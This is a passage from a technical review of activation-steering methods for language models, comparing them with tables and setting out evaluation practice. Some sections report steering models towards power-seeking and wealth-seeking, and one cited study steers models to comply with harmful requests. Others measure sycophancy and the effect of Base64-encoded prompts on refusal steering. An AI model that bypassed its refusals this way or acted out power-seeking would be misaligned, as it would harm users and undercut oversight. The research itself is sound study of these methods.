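where $\mathcal{N}_t$ is the set of other concepts and the columns of $W_t$ are the $k$ leading eigenvectors of $A_t$. These are the directions in which the target's activations spread widely and the others' do not. The second formula keeps only the part of the mean difference that lies along them. A larger $r$ penalises shared directions more heavily.

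To test the idea, they built vectors for ten AxBench concepts, taking about 90% of the examples from one subject area. Without the projection, this imbalance cut the steering score from 0.565 to 0.306, and the vectors pointed largely towards the subject, with a cosine similarity of 0.85. With the projection, the score was 0.543 and the similarity was 0.07. This is good evidence that confounded data can make a vector much less effective, and that using other concepts' data can recover much of the lost performance.

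The size of the improvement depends on what the user wants. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B. Topic scores run from 0 to 2, and the others from 0 to 100.

| Method | Topics | Big Five traits | Emotions | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 | 79.5 |
| Prompt | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 | 71.9 |
| Difference of means | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 | 84.8 |
| Covariance method, same settings throughout | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
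| Covariance method, tuned settings | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 92.2 |

On topics, the projection nearly doubled the score of the difference of means but still scored below prompting. On personality traits, it helped only after tuning $k$ and $r$, and one setting did slightly worse than the plain difference of means. Some of the tuned version's lead therefore comes from a search that the difference of means does not require.

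The prompt was also a single generic instruction to focus on incorporating the concept, which seems to suit topics better than traits. A more carefully written prompt might have narrowed the gap on traits and emotions.

The covariance method had a larger advantage in long conversations. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3 8B towards five topics over 20 turns and measured the share of replies that were both on topic and reasonably fluent. From the start of the conversation to the end, that share fell from 93% to 80% with the covariance method, from 91% to 71% with prompting, and from 36% to 10% with the difference of means. The test covered 30 conversations per method, so the covariance method's lead over prompting is less certain than its much larger lead over the difference of means.

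### Steering that imitates a prompt

To study the gap between steering and prompting, Heyman and Vandeputte ran a model on the same response with and without a steering instruction in the prompt, and measured how the instruction changed the activations. The change was large at some tokens and tiny at others, whereas a standard steering vector adds the same amount at every token.

They therefore trained vectors whose strength depends on the current activation:

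$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\max(0,\ \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h} + b)\,\mathbf{v}$$

Training adjusts $\mathbf{v}$, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ so that the steered activations match those produced by the prompt. If the term in brackets is zero or negative at a token, the method does not change the activation there. The prompt is needed only for training.

The table compares this method with fixed-strength vectors trained on the same objective. Trait scores run from 0 to 100 and are reported at the same coherence that prompting achieves. Topic scores are AxBench scores, which run from 0 to 2.

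| Method | Traits, Llama 3.2 3B | Traits, Llama 3.1 8B | Traits, Qwen2.5 7B | Topics, Gemma 2 2B | Topics, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Trained, fixed strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Trained, varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 | 0.367 | 0.900 |
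| Trained, fixed strength, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Trained, varying strength, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The full method beat prompting in all five columns, including both AxBench subsets. The margins were small except for traits in Qwen and topics in the smaller Gemma. The smaller Gemma's answers also became noticeably less relevant to the user's request.

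Most of the improvement came from training vectors at every layer. With vectors at every layer, letting the strength vary added little and lowered the score in one column. Varying the strength mattered more for traits when the vector was at a single layer. The table does not include difference-of-means vectors applied at every layer, so it cannot separate the benefit of extra layers from that of training.

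The AxBench result may also be partly due to the training data. A stronger model wrote the example responses, while the prompted Gemma models wrote their own, so the vectors may have been trained on better answers than the prompt produced. Even so, the result shows that activation steering can match a prompt on topics if the user trains the vectors.

### Choosing heads or attention subspaces

Several methods combine the top-down and bottom-up approaches by deriving a vector from contrasting examples and applying it to selected parts of the model. Izawa and colleagues traced persona vectors to a single attention layer and found three heads in it that contributed most to every trait. Steering only those heads amplified the traits with less loss of coherence than steering the residual stream.

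#### LocUS

Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, choose heads from the whole model by the words they promote. They first draw up a list of words tied to the property, such as "terrible" and "wonderful" for sentiment. Each word has a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to write it. For each head, they measure how much of its output $Y$ these directions can reconstruct:

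$$e = 1 - \frac{\lVert Y - UC \rVert^2}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

The columns of $U$ are the word directions, and $C$ holds the best weights for a small set of them. LocUS keeps the heads whose $e$ is more than two standard deviations above the average, which is at most about 5% of all heads. In each of these heads, it restricts the difference of means to the directions of 20 words.

Tallini and colleagues compared LocUS with a difference of means at every layer. Toxicity is the percentage of toxic outputs, sentiment is the percentage of positive outputs, and sycophancy is scored from 0 to 100. Lower is better on every measure. Perplexity measures how badly the steered model predicts ordinary Wikipedia text. Without steering, it was between 6.8 and 10.7.

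| Model and task | No steering | Difference of means | LocUS | Perplexity, difference of means | Perplexity, LocUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, toxicity | 23.7 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Mistral 7B, sentiment | 63.0 | 25.4 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 11.6 |
| Mistral 7B, sycophancy | 66.5 | 61.5 | 52.0 | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B, toxicity | 24.1 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek 7B, sentiment | 65.8 | 36.5 | 0.7 | 8.4 | 13.8 |
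| DeepSeek 7B, sycophancy | 57.0 | 41.5 | 14.9 | 11.4 | 20.4 |
| Llama 8B, toxicity | 13.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 11.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 8B, sentiment | 67.5 | 31.8 | 11.9 | 8.6 | 13.6 |
| Llama 8B, sycophancy | 80.9 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 9.5 | 11.4 |

LocUS shifted the behaviour more than the difference of means did in eight of nine cases, but usually with less fluent text. Its clearest advantage was on toxicity in Mistral, where the two methods had the same perplexity. In the other cases, some of the gap comes from the rule for choosing a strength, which picked the strongest effect that at most doubled perplexity and kept MMLU accuracy within 1% of the unsteered value. As the strength rose, the difference of means lost MMLU accuracy while LocUS mostly lost fluency, so the rule allowed stronger steering with LocUS.

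In the ablations, choosing heads accounted for most of the gain, and restricting the vector to word directions mainly preserved MMLU scores. Sentiment on Mistral was an exception, as restricting the vector at every layer without choosing heads left 0.8% of reviews positive at a perplexity of 7.9, beating full LocUS on both measures.

In one test, no method reduced sycophancy in Llama. In another, Tang and colleagues suppressed it with a persona vector, but their model showed little sycophancy to begin with, so the two tests probably used quite different prompts. Sycophancy may also be a poor fit for a method based on vocabulary, since agreeing with a user requires no particular words.

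#### DISCO

DISCO, from Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, moves the difference of means inside the attention heads. A head compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each earlier token to decide how much attention each one gets. It then averages the earlier tokens' *values*, which carry the information. DISCO adds one vector to the queries and another, $\mathbf{v}$, to the values, which changes the head's output at token $t$ to

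$$\tilde{a}_t = \tilde{A}_t V + \alpha_v \mathbf{v}$$

where $\tilde{A}_t$ is the attention pattern after the change to the query. Adding a fixed vector to the keys would have no effect, because it would raise the match with every earlier token equally.

Torop and colleagues steered towards three behaviours, and a judge rated the answers from 1 to 4. For every method, they only used strengths that left at most 3% of validation answers ungrammatical or incoherent, so the scores are easier to compare than those for LocUS.

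| Model and behaviour | No steering | Residual stream | Head outputs | Attention inputs | Queries and values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, power-seeking | 1.83 | 2.49 | 2.62 | 2.91 | 3.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, corrigibility | 1.94 | 2.78 | 2.59 | 2.99 | 3.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, wealth-seeking | 1.71 | 2.11 | 2.14 | 2.25 | 2.47 |
| Gemma 2 9B, power-seeking | 1.62 | 2.57 | 2.27 | 2.61 | 2.70 |
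| Gemma 2 9B, corrigibility | 1.56 | 2.45 | 1.87 | 3.03 | 3.61 |
| Gemma 2 9B, wealth-seeking | 1.56 | 2.09 | 1.87 | 1.94 | 2.13 |

Selecting heads did not help by itself. Steering the outputs of the heads that best separated the examples did worse than steering the residual stream in four of the six rows. Steering the input to the attention layer, without selecting heads, did better than steering the residual stream in five of the six. Where the vector is added therefore seems to matter more here than which heads are selected.

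Using separate strengths for queries and values improved results further. Queries could be pushed three to eight times harder than values before the text degraded, so a single strength for both leaves the queries understeered. The advantage was smaller for suppressing behaviours, and steering the residual stream suppressed power-seeking in Gemma better than DISCO did.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* also found that steering attention heads reduced sycophancy more effectively than steering elsewhere in the model. Steering the MLP layers sometimes did worse than the baseline, even though probes on those layers detected sycophancy accurately. Tallini and colleagues attribute the weak results of steering heads chosen by probes to the same difference between detecting a property and writing it into the output.

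These results weaken the suggestion by Brumley and colleagues that broad behaviours are too spread out for a few heads to control. Steering a small share of heads can change toxicity, sentiment and some traits. However, the model may not normally rely on those heads alone, and the causal test used to build function vectors may not identify them.

### Failures that scores can miss

Kang and colleagues list one reply from Llama 3.1 8B as a success at steering towards both German and brevity. The user asked how vaccinations work and what herd immunity is, and the model replied, "Vakzine schützt vor Infektionen: - Kein Infektion: Kein Krankheit, keine Schmerzen" (roughly, "Vaccine protects against infections: no infection: no illness, no pain"). The reply is short and recognisably German, but it uses the wrong form of "no" twice and leaves out herd immunity. The brevity score measures only the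 reduction in length, so omitting half the answer raises it.

Repetition is more common at high steering strengths. Xenos and colleagues gave their judge an invented example of very poor fluency that begins "the the market was was going to buy the buy things". A topic or sentiment classifier could still accept such text. Repetition can also appear late in a conversation whose first reply looked fine. With difference-of-means steering, the share of reasonably fluent replies fell from 65% to 13% over 20 turns.

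A short sample can also end before the text changes direction. Tallini and colleagues show a review that LocUS steered towards negative sentiment. It complains about the "stupidity" of a series' first episode, then breaks off at "But now, after watching this one, it", where the next few words might have been praise.

### What to try first

For a trait, style or topic, the following order avoids the more expensive methods until they are needed.

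1. Write a prompt, and add about three examples if the instruction alone is not enough. If the request involves exact words or a fixed layout, there is little reason to go further. Steering makes more sense if the prompt loses its effect in long conversations, or if the user wants to adjust the behaviour by degrees.

2. Build a difference-of-means vector from answers that the same model gives under opposite instructions. Several instructions on each side will reduce the influence of any one wording. Try a few layers, including some in the first half of the model.

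3. Raise the strength until fluency drops. Torop and colleagues find the largest strength that spoils at most 3% of validation answers, then test ten evenly spaced strengths up to that limit. Xenos and colleagues express the strength as a fraction of each activation's length, which makes values easier to carry over between layers and models.

4. Compare steered and unsteered answers to individual inputs, because a good average can hide inputs that moved the wrong way. Some checks should run for several turns and include requests the model ought to refuse. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) offers a wider set of tests, covering fluency, relevance, knowledge, truthfulness and social bias.

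5. If the text breaks before the behaviour is strong enough, change the method according to the problem. The covariance method is a good next step when the examples share an unwanted subject or style and data for five to ten other concepts is available. Moving the vector to queries and values also needs no training. LocUS suits properties with a distinctive vocabulary, such as toxicity. Vectors trained at every layer to imitate a prompt take more work, but they have the best results so far on both traits and topics. A user who can keep the instruction in the prompt may also get more from combining the two. On formatting instructions, adding a trained vector at one layer raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 85.7% with the prompt alone to 93.1%.

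## How to compare steering methods fairly

Published comparisons often change several things at once. For example, in the 2024 test of function vectors against in-context vectors, the researchers tuned only the in-context vectors. A fair comparison gives every method the same chance to do well and measures side effects as carefully as intended effects.

### Early criteria

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) wrote *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* when many tests of steering used multiple-choice questions. They proposed that a test should use open-ended text, consider the probabilities the model assigns to that text, allow comparison between behaviours and include a baseline.

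Two of their examples show why the format and the probabilities matter. They steered Llama 2-Chat towards corrigibility and asked whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone. The model authorised the change when the question listed two lettered options, but when the question had no options, it replied that it could not change its tone "without proper authorization".

In the other example, they steered the model towards short-sightedness and asked whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. At the point of decision, the model gave "latter" and "immediate" a probability of 39% each. It chose to wait, which made the vector seem to have failed, but another random draw could have reversed the answer.

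Pres and colleagues measured how steering changed the likelihood of prewritten continuations that showed or opposed a behaviour. Scoring the two groups separately shows whether a vector promotes one kind of text or only suppresses the other. The short-sightedness vector, for instance, made both kinds less likely. They concluded that some vectors worked less well than earlier papers had reported. However, GPT-4 wrote the continuations, and Llama might never produce such text itself, so the test only partly meets their requirement for open-ended text.

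### The procedure

**A fair comparison includes several functional and several behavioural tasks.** A method may suit only one kind. AUSteer raised accuracy on arithmetic problems in its original tests. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* tested whether methods can make a model express a concept, and there AUSteer did no better than a random vector. However, it used a version of AUSteer that changed only ten activation units, far fewer than the original allowed, so the change of task may not fully explain the weaker result. Using several tasks of each kind also keeps one unusual task from deciding the comparison.

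**A fair comparison gives every method the same examples.** Each method can turn them into whatever it needs, such as contrasting pairs or shuffled prompts. It helps to repeat the test with different amounts of data, because the methods could rank differently with ten examples than with a hundred. In Gemma 2 9B, the difference of means kept much of its full effect with only a few examples, while several trained methods needed many more.

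**Every method should get the same tuning budget**, covering layers, strengths, numbers of heads, prompt templates and anything else the researcher searches over. Identical settings can favour some methods over others. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* applies all single-layer methods at layer 20, to match the original set-ups of three trained methods. That layer is 77% of the way up the smaller Gemma 2 but only 48% of the way up the larger one. The difference of means might have done better at another layer, especially in the smaller model.

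**Choosing settings on held-out data makes the comparison fairer.** The simplest way is to build the vector on one set of examples, tune it on a second and compute the final score on a third. Wu and colleagues kept tuning and scoring separate in AxBench, which stops lucky settings from inflating the score, but they judged each of 14 steering strengths on only five answers. A poorly chosen strength lowers the score of any method that has one to adjust, which puts these methods at a disadvantage to prompting. A larger tuning set would reduce this disadvantage.

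Evaluators should count an output that is too broken to grade as a failure, because leaving it out can raise a method's score, as it may have done in the 2024 study. Sampling several outputs per prompt also helps with cases like the car question.

A fair comparison should also include a check of the automatic judge against human ratings. In AxBench, five people each rated 30 steered outputs, and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (correlations of 0.58 and 0.57). Both correlations are modest, so a small difference between methods is convincing only when measured over many outputs.

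A fair comparison should include four baselines. The unsteered model shows how much of the behaviour was already present. A random vector shows how much of the change any vector of the same size would cause. Prompting shows whether the user needs steering, and fine-tuning shows how well the same labelled examples work when used to change the weights instead.

A good random control vector resembles the real one in everything except its meaning. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* builds one by shuffling the labels before taking a difference of means. For a function vector, the equivalent is a sum of average outputs from randomly chosen attention heads. The random vector should be applied at the same size as the real one. Tuning its strength for the best score instead will tend to make it too weak to do anything, so the control will not show how much damage strong steering causes.

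The prompting baseline should include more than one wording. In the larger Gemma 2, a blunt instruction to include the concept "even if it is not related to the question" raised concept ratings by 1.45 points on a scale from 0 to 2, the most of any method in the English test, but lowered relevance by 0.51 points. Prompts that another model wrote for each concept raised concept ratings by 1.08 points and lowered relevance by only 0.04. Changing a prompt's wording, like changing a vector's strength, can therefore change both the size of the effect and its side effects.

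A fair comparison repeats the test over different models, formats and random seeds. The choice of training examples alone can decide whether a weak method seems to work. With 24 examples per concept, the difference of means raised the combined score in the smaller Gemma 2 by an average of 0.027. For a typical concept, the standard deviation across five samples of training examples was 0.039, larger than the average gain.

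Measuring only the concept can also make a vector seem to transfer across languages better than it does. In the smaller model, the difference of means raised concept ratings by 0.31 points both in English and across four other languages. But the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 points in English to 0.61 in the others, and the loss of fluency grew from 0.26 to 0.58.

### Why one strength per method misleads

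A steering vector's effect and side effects depend on its strength, so a score at one strength reflects the choice of strength as much as the method. The invented figures below illustrate this. "Effect" is the percentage of answers that show the desired trait, and "loss" is the drop in accuracy on an unrelated test, in percentage points.

| Strength | Method A, effect | Method A, loss | Method B, effect | Method B, loss |
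|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 4 | 15 | 1 |
| 2 | 60 | 15 | 30 | 2 |
| 4 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 6 |

Comparing methods A and B at the same strength is a poor basis for choosing between them. At a strength of 2, A looks twice as effective as B, but B looks much safer. When both produce a 60% effect, A lowers accuracy by 15 points and B lowers it by 6. At a 30% effect, A lowers it by 4 points and B by 2. B is the better method at both levels, but it needs a higher strength to produce the same effect.

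A fair comparison tests each method at a range of strengths and plots effect against side effects, with one curve for each method. If one method has smaller side effects at every level of effect, it is better on those measures. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how strong an effect the user needs. A method with no adjustable strength appears as a single point.

The curves also need to cover some of the same success rates. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) steered models to comply with harmful requests. In Gemma 2 9B, ordinary vector addition succeeded on 30–40% of requests but reduced accuracy on other tasks by 10–20%. A method that rotates activations within a fixed plane preserved accuracy but succeeded on fewer than 10% of requests. Because the success rates were so different, we can't tell from these figures alone which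 method would reduce accuracy less at the same success rate.

The effect of steering strength can also depend on the layer. In AxBench, raising the strength always made answers less relevant to the user's instruction. In later layers it also kept making the concept more prominent, but in earlier layers the concept score rose and then fell, so raising the strength past that peak made both scores worse. A single default strength could fall on either side of the peak.

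### Matching methods by angle

Another approach is to compare methods when they disturb the model's activations by the same amount. One possible measure is the angle between the state before steering, $\mathbf{h}$, and the state afterwards, $\mathbf{h}'$:

$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{\mathbf{h}^\top \mathbf{h}'}{\lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert\, \lVert \mathbf{h}' \rVert}\right)$$

Suppose the steering vector has length 5 and is at right angles to the state. Adding it turns a state of length 10 by about 27 degrees, but a state of length 50 by only about 6 degrees. Measuring steering strength by this angle therefore lets us compare models and layers whose activations differ in size. The angle ignores changes in the state's length, but most components of a transformer rescale the state before using it, so the state's direction usually matters more.

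Nguyen and colleagues use an angle to match Slerp and COAST, two methods that preserve the state's length. Slerp turns the state directly towards or away from the steering direction. COAST reaches the same alignment with that direction by a route that should disturb other features less. The researchers used the same intervention sites for every method, but tested ordinary addition at coefficients from −10 to 10 without converting them to angles.

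Their angle setting specifies a target alignment, which they multiply by the state's original alignment to avoid large changes to unrelated tokens. The angle by which activations turn therefore differs from the setting. Suppose a state has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the steering direction, or an angle of about 78 degrees. A setting of 60 degrees gives a target of $\cos 60° \times 0.2 = 0.1$, or about 84 degrees, so slerp would turn the state by only about 6 degrees. Comparisons that match methods by angle should use the measured turn instead of the setting.

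The paper's main comparison of COAST and Slerp also averages over settings from 0 to 180 degrees, which include targets on both sides of the steering direction. In Llama 3.2 3B, for example, the average success rate was 54.8% for COAST and 52.7% for Slerp. These averages do not show which method is better at the setting a user would choose.

An angle treats every direction as equally costly to disturb. The paper's measure of *collateral damage* gives more weight to directions that the model uses heavily on ordinary text:

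$$J = (\mathbf{h}' - \mathbf{h})^\top \Sigma\, (\mathbf{h}' - \mathbf{h}), \qquad \Sigma = \operatorname{mean}\left(\mathbf{h}_{\text{ref}}\mathbf{h}_{\text{ref}}^\top\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{\text{ref}}$ stands for activations from 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, accuracy fell as collateral damage rose on all six benchmarks, with correlations below −0.9. But the measurements came from steering at different strengths, and a stronger push raises $J$ and tends to lower accuracy. A simpler measure, such as the size of the push, might have correlated almost as well. A better test would compare several directions at the same angle.

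When one method adds a vector at a single layer and another adds vectors at every layer, the researcher can compare the angles at the last layer, where all the added vectors have taken effect. Both methods should process the same fixed text, since their own outputs would soon diverge. The angles measure how much each method disturbs the model, but the researcher still needs the curves to see what the user gains.

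### AxBench's combined score

A benchmark often combines effect and side effects into one number, as AxBench does with its harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{c} + \dfrac{1}{r} + \dfrac{1}{f}}$$

where $c$, $r$ and $f$ are the ratings from 0 to 2 for concept, relevance and fluency, and any zero makes $S$ zero.

| Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Combined score | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
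| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Complete success |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | The answer drifted from the instruction |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | The wording was awkward |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | The concept was barely present |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Steering had no visible effect |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | The text was unreadable |

The harmonic mean has a clear advantage over an ordinary average because it stops a method from making up for unreadable text by mentioning the concept often. An ordinary average would give the last two answers 1.33 each. But the harmonic mean can give different failures the same score. A drifting answer and an awkward one both get 1.5, and a vector that does nothing and one that destroys the text both get zero. A user would raise the strength of the vector that does nothing and lower the strength of the one that destroys the text.

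The formula can produce only five values for a single answer: 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. A method's average of 0.75 could mean that half its answers scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0, or that three-quarters scored 1 and the rest scored 0. Reporting the three average ratings and the share of zeros next to the combined score makes the result much easier to interpret.

### SteerScope

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* introduced SteerScope in October 2026. It covers 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, plus a random-vector control, and uses the 2B and 9B instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models. Of its 15 metrics, one measures how clearly the steered text expresses a concept. Eleven measure side effects, from fluency and mathematics to social bias and needless refusals. The other three cover transfer to other languages and dependence on training data.

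The researchers tested each adjustable method over a range of strengths and plotted the concept score against a composite of the side effects:

$$D = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} D_j$$

$D_j$ is how much metric $j$ worsens compared with no steering, as a fraction of that metric's full range. A composite of 0.10 means that the eleven metrics worsened by an average of 10% of their ranges.

No activation method in either model expressed the concept more strongly than prompt steering without also having a larger composite side effect. A-PSR, which uses trained vectors to imitate a prompt at every layer, came closest. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

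A separate part of the study gives exact figures for English prompts, using 50 concepts with 20 instructions per concept. All changes are relative to the unsteered model, on scales from 0 to 2. Each method uses a single steering strength, the one with the best average combined score.

| Model and method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Combined score gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
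| Gemma 2 2B, prompt steering | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 0.844 |
| Gemma 2 2B, difference of means | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.219 |
| Gemma 2 2B, A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 0.947 |
| Gemma 2 2B, random vector | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.004 | −0.006 |
| Gemma 2 9B, prompt steering | 1.084 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 1.028 |
| Gemma 2 9B, difference of means | 0.457 | 0.379 | 0.138 | 0.346 |
| Gemma 2 9B, A-PSR | 1.410 | 0.198 | 0.104 | 1.180 |
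| Gemma 2 9B, random vector | 0.034 | 0.016 | 0.026 | 0.027 |

A-PSR has the highest combined score in both models, but it loses four to five times as much relevance as prompting, so prompting is the better choice when answers need to stay on the subject. The difference of means is a poor choice on these figures because it has less effect than prompting and does more damage on every measure shown.

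Neither A-PSR nor prompt steering is better on both measures. A-PSR has the stronger effect, but prompt steering does less damage, so either can be a reasonable choice, depending on how much damage the user will accept.

The finding also depends on how the composite weights its metrics, so the researchers recalculated it with a million random sets of weights. When all sets of weights were equally likely, prompting was unbeaten in more than 99.8% of draws for both models. When a few metrics received most of the weight, this fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. A user who cares about only one or two side effects should therefore look at those metrics directly.

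The composite can also hide damage in one metric behind an improvement in another. Some apparent improvements may come from broken text, because a model that writes nonsense neither gives harmful instructions nor refuses harmless requests. This may help explain why methods' rankings on needless refusals had little or even negative correlation with their rankings on most other side effects.

The researchers chose the strengths in the table using the same prompts they used for evaluation, which they acknowledge may make the scores slightly too high. The bias is probably small, since they chose only one strength per method from at most 14 values.

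SteerScope tests sparse autoencoder features and AUSteer, which are both bottom-up in some sense, but not function vectors. All its steering targets are concepts to express in the text. Its mathematics and knowledge tests measure whether steering damages existing abilities, not whether a vector can make the model perform a precise task. So it provides good evidence about steering towards concepts but does not settle whether bottom-up methods are better for functional tasks.

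### FaithSteer-BENCH

Someone who deploys a steering vector usually has to pick one strength and keep it. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering methods remain reliable at a fixed strength. It sets each method's strength using separate calibration data, then applies three pass-or-fail tests, called *gates*. The first checks whether the vector controls the behaviour, the second whether the model keeps its general abilities, and the third whether control persists when the prompt changes.

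The study tests six models and four top-down or mixed methods, all with multiple-choice questions. The combined results for refusal cover contrastive activation addition and inference-time intervention in four of the models. All eight combinations of method and model fail the first gate. Contrastive activation addition passes the second gate in all four models, while inference-time intervention passes it in none. Only one combination passes the third gate.

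A method can improve accuracy and still fail the first gate, because it must pass separate thresholds for final performance, improvement and consistency. Inference-time intervention failed despite raising Gemma 7B's accuracy on the refusal questions from 32% to 74%. The choice of steering strength may have contributed to failures at the second gate, because the calibration maximizes control without accounting for side effects. Inference-time intervention might have passed at a lower strength.

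The third gate measures how much of the steered score remains under the most damaging change to the prompt. For all eight combinations, that change was encoding the prompt in Base64, which turns ordinary text into a string of letters and digits. The table gives the average probability of the intended answer, with contrastive activation addition:

| Model | No steering | Steered | Steered, Base64 prompt | Share retained |
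|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 76% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 83% |

Every Base64 score is close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing between two answers. The models may have been unable to read the question, in which case the result is weak evidence about the vector. Gemma is the only model to pass, but its Base64 score is no better than the others'. It retains a larger share of its original steered score because that score was the lowest. A better measure would compare steered and unsteered models on the same changed prompt, as SteerScope does for different languages.

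Ding and colleagues acknowledge that testing at a single strength cannot show the whole trade-off. Such a test works best after curves across many strengths have been used to find a good method and a promising range. It can then check whether a setting chosen from the curves still works on new prompts.

### The missing experiment

None of these benchmarks explains why function vectors did better on functional tasks and in-context vectors on behavioural ones in the 2024 study. The two methods differ both in how the researcher selects the vector and in where it enters the model. A crossed experiment would separate these choices by testing all four combinations on both kinds of task:

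| | Added at one layer | Added at every layer |
|---|---|---|
| **Selected by causal effect of heads** | Close to a function vector | New combination |
| **Taken from the whole-state contrast** | Close to contrastive activation addition | Close to an in-context vector |

Brumley and colleagues ran part of this experiment by moving each vector to different layers, but they did not match the total size of the change to the activations.

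#### Building comparable vectors

Both kinds of vector should come from the same positive and negative prompts. The residual stream is a sum, so the whole-state difference at layer $\ell$ is the sum of the differences in every component's output up to that layer. If all the prompts end in the same token, the original token vector cancels out:

$$\mathbf{v}^{\text{whole}}_\ell = \bar{\mathbf{h}}^+_\ell - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^-_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} \Big[ (\bar{m}^+_k - \bar{m}^-_k) + \sum_j (\bar{a}^+_{kj} - \bar{a}^-_{kj}) \Big]$$

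The head-based vector keeps only the terms from the set $A$ of heads with the largest causal effects:

$$\mathbf{v}^{\text{heads}}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell}\ \sum_{j:\, a_{kj} \in A} (\bar{a}^+_{kj} - \bar{a}^-_{kj})$$

The two vectors then differ only in which components they include. An ordinary function vector has no subtraction and can include heads from later layers, so the experiment should test it as an extra condition. If the version with subtraction steers behaviour better than the ordinary one, some of the weakness of function vectors comes from unwanted content they share with the negative examples.

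The head search also needs a fair target for behavioural tasks, which have no single correct first token. One option is to score each head by how much restoring its output favours a whole response with the behaviour, $y^+$, over one without it, $y^-$:

$$s(a_{\ell j}) = \Delta\left[\frac{\log P(y^+)}{|y^+|} - \frac{\log P(y^-)}{|y^-|}\right]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change caused by restoring the head's average output from the positive prompts, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The negative prompts should contain responses without the behaviour, because shuffled positive responses would keep their tone.

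#### Running the comparison

All four combinations should use the same token positions, such as the last prompt token and every generated token. Each should get the same number of tuning trials, and for single-layer steering that number should include the layer search. The researcher can then compare full curves and match the combinations by the angle of the final state. Without that match, steering at every layer might win only because it steers more strongly.

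A reasonable first version would use six functional and six behavioural tasks, three models, five random seeds and ten strengths. Testing four combinations would require 7,200 evaluations, not counting the search over layers and heads. The researcher could reduce this number by tuning on one seed and using the others only for the final test.

Different explanations of the 2024 results predict different patterns:

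| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| A few heads carry precise tasks, and broad behaviours are spread across the model | Head-based vectors win on functional tasks and whole-state vectors win on behavioural tasks, wherever the vectors enter |
| The place where the vector enters matters most | One layer wins on functional tasks and every layer wins on behavioural tasks, with either kind of vector |
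| Each kind of vector needs its own site | Head-based vectors work best at one layer and whole-state vectors work best at every layer, on both kinds of task |
| The original head search was unsuited to behaviour | Head-based vectors do badly on behaviour when chosen by the first token, but well when chosen by the whole response |
| Unequal tuning or data caused the gap | The four combinations perform about equally once they have the same examples and tuning budget |

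More than one explanation could be correct. For example, the choice of heads could matter for naming capitals while the site matters for tone. The analysis should therefore estimate the effects of head choice and site separately for each kind of task, and check whether those effects hold across individual tasks.

SteerScope already partly tests whether it matters where steering is applied for concepts. It includes trained prompt-imitating vectors in a single-layer version, S-PSR, and an every-layer version, A-PSR. In the smaller Gemma 2, moving from one layer to every layer increased the concept gain on English prompts from 0.78 to 1.31 and cut the loss of fluency from 0.38 to 0.07. The larger model showed the same pattern, with smaller differences. This suggests that steering at every layer works better for expressing concepts, although the every-layer version also has many more trained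 parameters. SteerScope has no similar pair for vectors built from attention heads, or for tasks with one correct answer.
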